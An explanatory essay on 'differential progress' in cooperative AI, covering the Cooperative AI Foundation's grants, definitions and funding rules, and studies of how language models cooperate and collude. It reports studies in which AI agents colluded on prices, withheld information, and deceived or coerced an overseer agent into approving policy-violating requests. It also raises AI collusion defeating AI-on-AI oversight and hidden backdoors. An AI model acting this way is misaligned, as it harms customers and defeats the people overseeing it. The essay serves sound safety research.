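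This evidence is subject to survivorship bias, because the large groups that exist today are the ones that lasted, and many empires did not. Larger structures also haven't replaced smaller ones everywhere, since single-celled organisms still thrive. A more serious problem is that a group can be effective without being good for people. A state that conquers its neighbours grows whether or not its new subjects are better off. And if competition between groups drove these transitions, as Dafoe and colleagues suggest, the success of large groups partly reflects how well they fought.

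Large groups can also fight larger wars. In the Second World War, states organised whole economies and millions of soldiers, which took a great deal of cooperation within each state and alliance, and tens of millions of people died.

On the other hand, larger groups mean fewer parties that can fight each other. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for Tullock contests with any number of contestants. When r = 1 and the prize is worth 100, ten contestants waste 90 between them and two waste 50. If ten groups merge into two, the waste falls as long as the prize grows by less than 80 per cent. The history of larger groups supports the hypothesis only if those groups reduced the number of conflicts by more than they raised the stakes, and a list of successful transitions is not enough to establish that.

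### When some gain more than others

The hypothesis assumes that gains are widely shared, but new technology often reaches some people first. In the two-industry example, if one group learns to form a cartel before the other, it gains 36 and the other loses 54.

Uneven coercive skill can reduce total waste while leaving one side much worse off. In the contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, if one side's effort becomes three times as effective, both sides cut their spending to 18.75, because the weaker side has less hope of winning and the stronger side needs to do less. The stronger side wins 75 per cent of the time, and its average gain rises from 25 to 56.25, while the weaker side's falls from 25 to 6.25. A funder who looked only at the total would count this as an improvement, but it is hardly the broad improvement that Dafoe and colleagues had in mind.

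Unequal power can also damage cooperation itself. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four AI agents drew money from a shared pool of $120. After each round, the remaining money doubled, up to a maximum of $120, so together they could take $60 a round indefinitely. Agents with equal power kept the pool close to full. As the researchers made power more unequal, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

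Differences in ability between models do not reliably protect outsiders from collusion. Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a smaller one, and the two still raised prices by 21 per cent, almost as much as two equal models. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. However, leading doesn't necessarily increase profits. Among the models that could keep prices high in Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices and earned the least, because its rivals undercut it by a few cents and took its customers.

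One reason Dafoe and colleagues gave for expecting cooperative skills to spread is that people benefit from helping others become better cooperators. This is persuasive for trading partners, who both gain if they can reach agreements more easily, but much less so for the members of a cartel, who have no reason to teach their customers how to organise against them.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

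*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early reason to doubt that general progress in AI would make systems more cooperative without special effort. Seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, each token contributed was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the giver. The copies could also choose to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other.

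Llama-3.3-70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment that inspired the study. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and some of its responses included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The average for o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest, though the 12.6 comes from a single run.

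Larger and later studies also found no simple trend. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its smaller ones.

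Extra memory can have equally mixed effects. In one set of tests in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions when it was shown one past round, but in only 25 per cent when it was shown 80 rounds. Three other models cooperated almost all the time, however many rounds they were shown.

These games all involve some temptation to defect. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed it in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where ten copies of a model needed information from each other to complete tasks. The copies lost nothing by sharing, and the researchers told each one to maximise the group's revenue. Across eight models, general capability did not predict how well the group did. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

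To find out whether the agents lacked the ability or the propensity to help, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, groups of o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the best result, so they could do the work. When software made the requests and the agents had to answer them, they reached only 15 per cent, so they mainly lacked the propensity. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 per cent in the same test.

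A low rate of cooperation isn't always a fault. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. An agent that cooperated with everyone would reward extortion. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once was the correct choice for the self-interested agents that Tewolde and colleagues studied. Nearly all the recent models defected, with or without reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. When contracts or mediators made cooperation advantageous, the models most often cited self-interest as their reason for cooperating.

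None of this refutes the hypothesis, which is about gains in cooperative competence, not general ability. But it means developers cannot rely on general progress to supply those gains. More specific measures can help. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents a small bonus for each truthful answer, models that had withheld information began to share it. Models that were willing to help but worked badly needed explicit instructions instead. Telling them what to request, send and submit roughly doubled their output.

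## How has the Cooperative AI Foundation applied the idea?

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on cooperation and AI. Its $15 million in funding came from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. Its trustees include Allan Dafoe and Jesse Clifton, who also works on grants at Macroscopic Ventures.

Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, gave the idea its present name in an online seminar in March 2022. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they argued that the foundation should improve skills that robustly raise social welfare rather than dangerously dual-use ones. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They added that nobody could tell whether such progress was happening unless it was rigorously defined and measured, and they presented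 early work on both problems.

The foundation made differential progress a principle for its funding. It wants cooperative capabilities to advance significantly relative to skills that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues had only asked whether researchers could find skills that favour cooperation, and the foundation committed to supporting such skills before anyone had answered that question.

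### A definition that includes outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation by its benefits to the participants, so firms that fix prices together are cooperating. The foundation instead defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. Social welfare includes customers' welfare, so the ability to form cartels would not qualify unless it did enough good elsewhere.

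In theory, this deals with exclusion, but it also makes cooperative capabilities good by definition, so the difficulty is now finding out which real skills meet the definition. Suppose better bargaining raises total welfare by 10 in an ordinary negotiation and lowers it by 30 where sellers can use it to collude. The skill then does good on average only if fewer than one in four settings allow such collusion. If firms later buy it mainly to set prices, it may stop qualifying even though the skill has not changed. If "robustly" means that a skill must do no harm in any common setting, better bargaining never qualified.

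The foundation acknowledges that researchers still need to define the skills properly. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who managed its research grants, offers a more practical definition in *Cooperative AI*, a post for beginners. Tilli describes cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and kinds of partner. A tester could then measure both how well the agent did and how well everyone did. An extortionist would do well only on the first measure, while an agent that gave everything away might do well only on the second.

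### Grants and teaching

Many of the foundation's early grants helped build the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the game theory of cooperation between machines. It gave another $450,000 to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine to test how language models negotiate, deceive and model other agents, partly so that people could defend themselves against deceptive or coercive models. It also gave £10,000 for work on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions to steer what other agents learn. The foundation's teaching material now describes opponent shaping as dual-use.

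*Research Grants 2025* (2025) listed the Cooperative AI Foundation's top priorities for that year as understanding and evaluating the capabilities and propensities that affect cooperation. Nearly three years after the seminar, the foundation was still asking for theory and experiments on how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible, in its detailed call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. It was particularly likely to fund measures that separate desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones.

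The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) gave 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical measures of the capabilities that enable coercion and to model the risks at different levels of capability. Such measures could help a funder notice when a project meant to help cooperation was also making threats more effective.

A grant of £74,344 to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk funded research on motives instead. Taylor's project examines whether training a model on more examples of, for example, spiteful behaviour makes it more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning.

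The foundation's online curriculum includes a unit, *Back-fire Risks*, on how work on cooperation could backfire. It says that essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others is dual-use. It warns against advancing such capabilities before researchers are confident they can solve alignment, because a misaligned system that could influence others would be much more dangerous. It also warns that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion.

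The foundation tells students that there is no clear answer yet to what differential development would look like in cooperative AI. It advises them to consider the risks each time they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. Because publication is often irreversible, it also advises them to err on the side of caution and consult colleagues who care about safety. In one exercise, students reread the papers from the course to look for possible harms. The advice is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of researchers with careers to build, and it sets no level of risk at which they should stop.

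### Limiting the power to commit

The foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks applies the principle in most detail to commitment. Hammond and colleagues looked for research directions that favour beneficial uses, but accepted that it will not generally be possible to isolate these completely. In ransomware attacks, for example, criminals who lock a victim's files can extort more if they can bind themselves to restore the files after payment. The victim wants them to keep this promise, but it makes the crime more profitable.

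Commitments can also be too rigid. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more credible, but there would have been little chance to override it once it was triggered.

Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the power of AI systems to commit. Agents would keep their commitments as circumstances change but could renegotiate them fairly and openly when necessary. Governments and developers would decide where agents may make binding commitments and ensure that people can intervene when the stakes are high. But Hammond and colleagues also observe that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. This means a limit that stops a disastrous threat may also weaken a useful promise.

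They expect norms and institutions to favour cooperation more clearly. If every agent had a unique identifier, others could check its record before dealing with it. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment for doing so. This reasoning is persuasive for crimes such as blackmail, but weaker for legal threats like those of Schelling's insurance company, because nobody punishes the company for suing.

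### Would these skills arrive anyway?

Interviewing Dafoe in 2025 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin objected that ordinary commercial development may deliver cooperative skill without a charity's help, because companies that sell AI agents want them to negotiate well. Dafoe agreed that almost any programme of AI development would produce some cooperative skill as a by-product. But he bet that early investment would make systems more cooperatively skilled, at any given level of general ability, than they would otherwise be. He compared this to having seat belts ready before fast cars.

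Dafoe was more doubtful about how far anyone can steer technology. He had studied the problem in his doctoral research and concluded that military and economic competition often removes the choice. For example, Japan's rulers gave up firearms for roughly 200 years, but they could not sustain that way of life after American steamships arrived in 1853. Steering also requires two workable paths to choose between. Dafoe pointed out that knowing the next workable step is enough to found a great business, so such opportunities rarely go unnoticed.

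Competition can also cancel out the effect of an effort that seemed to succeed. Researchers motivated by safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without these researchers the method might have arrived perhaps two years later, because companies needed it to make their products useful.

If the same is true of cooperative skills, a grant that brings one forward by two years adds two years of its effects, good or bad. The objection therefore weakens both the case for funding dual-use skills and the case against it. The objection matters least for work that companies have little reason to pay for. For example, a seller gains from an agent that bargains well, but not from one that refuses to collude against the seller's customers. The foundation's guidelines follow this logic, since it tries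 not to fund work that would soon happen anyway and is unlikely to support research aimed at commercially valuable results.

A more optimistic version of the objection is that sufficiently advanced AI will cooperate so well that it will solve the world's coordination problems by itself. Dafoe calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and gives reasons to doubt it. The goals of AI systems may differ far more than people's do, and designers may hide backdoors in their systems, triggers that completely change how a system behaves. Another agent might miss a backdoor even if it could inspect the system's internal workings.

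Tilli answers a related worry, that the field is building dangerous skills. Tilli's first reaction to the list of cooperative capabilities was that it sounded dangerous, and Tilli does not withdraw that judgement in the post. But others are already developing these capabilities, so Tilli sees the field's task as studying them and steering their development, more than advancing them. Dafoe's answer might lead a funder to pay for a better negotiating agent, whereas Tilli's would favour research into how negotiating agents affect the people they deal with. The foundation's 2025 priorities are closer to Tilli's view.

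Dafoe also wanted researchers to examine which parts of the field do good and which do harm. He said collusion was probably one of its biggest dangers, because many safety schemes rely on one AI system to watch another, and two systems that cooperate too well could defeat that oversight. He still favoured the field on balance because he considers global coordination so important to a good outcome.

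### A stricter condition

Safety researchers outside the field have proposed a similar rule with a clearer test. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that work meant to make AI safer often also makes it more capable in general, which can help or harm safety. They ask researchers to measure their work's effects on both safety and general capabilities, and to show that it improves the balance between the two. They say more cautious researchers should avoid raising general capabilities at all.

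Their example is anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice unusual inputs. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, so a higher detection score may only mean that the model is more capable. But some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much, and those count as differential progress.

The stricter version matters because the balance between cooperative and coercive skills can improve even as an agent becomes more dangerous. Suppose a training method raises an agent's score for reaching fair agreements from 10 to 20 and its score for effective coercion from 5 to 8. The ratio improves from 2 to 2.5, but the agent is much better at coercion. This might count as progress under the comparative wording of the foundation's principle, but it would violate a rule against raising coercive skill.

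Hendrycks and Mazeika compare safety with general ability, but the foundation needs a slightly different comparison. Training an agent to make credible threats might leave its scores in mathematics or programming unchanged. The training would then pass a test of whether it advances general capabilities, even though it made the agent more dangerous to bargain with. Researchers can still use their method if they add a measure of coercion. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study them, since the rest of the field will advance them anyway. This supports Tilli's view of the division of labour.

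The foundation's latest funding call comes close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's condition. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. ARIA is a British government research funder, and Google's charitable arm also supports the call. The full text, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, excludes work aimed mainly at increasing agents' capabilities, "including their general cooperative capabilities", without a clear safety motivation. Adding a safety analysis afterwards does not make such a proposal eligible. The rule is less strict than Hendrycks and Mazeika's because it concerns a project's main purpose, and a project with a good purpose may still make agents better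 at coercion.

The call also revives the 2020 paper's tentative preference for contracts over unilateral commitments. It seeks ways to make "mutually conditional commitments", revoke an agent's authority and defend against threats. It excludes experiments in simple repeated games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents with tools and memory. The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* require applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem.

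The Cooperative AI Foundation originally looked for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. In *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, it wrote that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than people had expected. That leaves fewer years to develop protective skills and institutions ahead of the agents that need them.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

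To measure progress, researchers must distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. An agent may be able to deceive but seldom do so, or it may try to deceive and fail. In the interview, Dafoe similarly distinguished niceness from skill at solving cooperation problems. He said that today's language models seem nice, but that people who have an AI system bargain for them will want it to represent their interests faithfully.

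Testing an agent's ability to coerce differs from testing its propensity to do so. If researchers tell an agent to coerce another and it succeeds, they learn that it has the ability, but not whether it would do so unprompted. If they give it an ordinary task and it makes no threats, they learn something about its propensity in that setting, though further training could change that propensity.

Propensities are also hard to sort into good and bad. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which may support cooperation in one context and provoke conflict in another. The foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism and wants propensities that produce mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

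In November 2025 Tilli proposed breaking cooperative behaviour into smaller parts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties in five clusters, developed from a workshop with academic and industry researchers. The properties include altruism, trustworthiness, coerciveness, deception and the search for agreements that leave everybody better off. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has each property and, separately, how that property affects what happens when agents interact.

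Tilli proposed this because results from simple games can mislead. Models may recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from their training data, respond to the wording instead of the payoffs, or detect that they are being tested. They may also cooperate because they are bad at strategy. A developer who mistook this for a disposition to cooperate might be surprised when a more capable successor defected. Games would remain useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

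Whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it, so the list does not rate properties as good or bad. An agent that always keeps its commitments is a good trading partner, but if it also coerces effectively and serves an extortionist, its reliability makes its threats more frightening. Tilli adds that commercial incentives for some properties are so strong that it may be more useful to ask how to reduce the risks of agents that have them than whether to allow them. This differs considerably from Clifton and Martin's 2022 proposal to choose the good skills and advance them. A list of separate properties can still support differential progress, but only after someone has worked out which combinations do good in which settings.

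### Measuring harmful influence

Hatz, Tilli and researchers at the foundation have since begun to measure dangerous capabilities. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other, so that later researchers can detect and reduce the risks. They knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents.

In three of their five settings, one agent asked a second agent, the overseer, to approve a request, and the overseer checked it against a written policy. The researchers designed every request so that the overseer had grounds to reject it. They compared the approval rate when they told the first agent to deceive, persuade or coerce the overseer with the rate when they gave no such instruction. Instructions to deceive raised the rate by 31 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 19, and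 instructions to coerce by 6.

Part of each increase may come from persistence, because agents told to exert influence could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. The evidence is weakest for coercion, which had no detectable effect in one of the three settings, and overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

The other two settings had no overseer. When agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, those that used deception reliably got a better slot, but persuasion and coercion gained little overall because more negotiations ended without a deal. When two agents did research together, an agent that set out to persuade its partner raised the partner's rate of changing direction by 21 percentage points.

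Because the researchers instructed the agents to exert influence, the results measure capability rather than propensity. They cover the harmful side that *CoopEval* left out. To show that a training method produces differential progress, researchers would have to run both kinds of test on a model before and after training.
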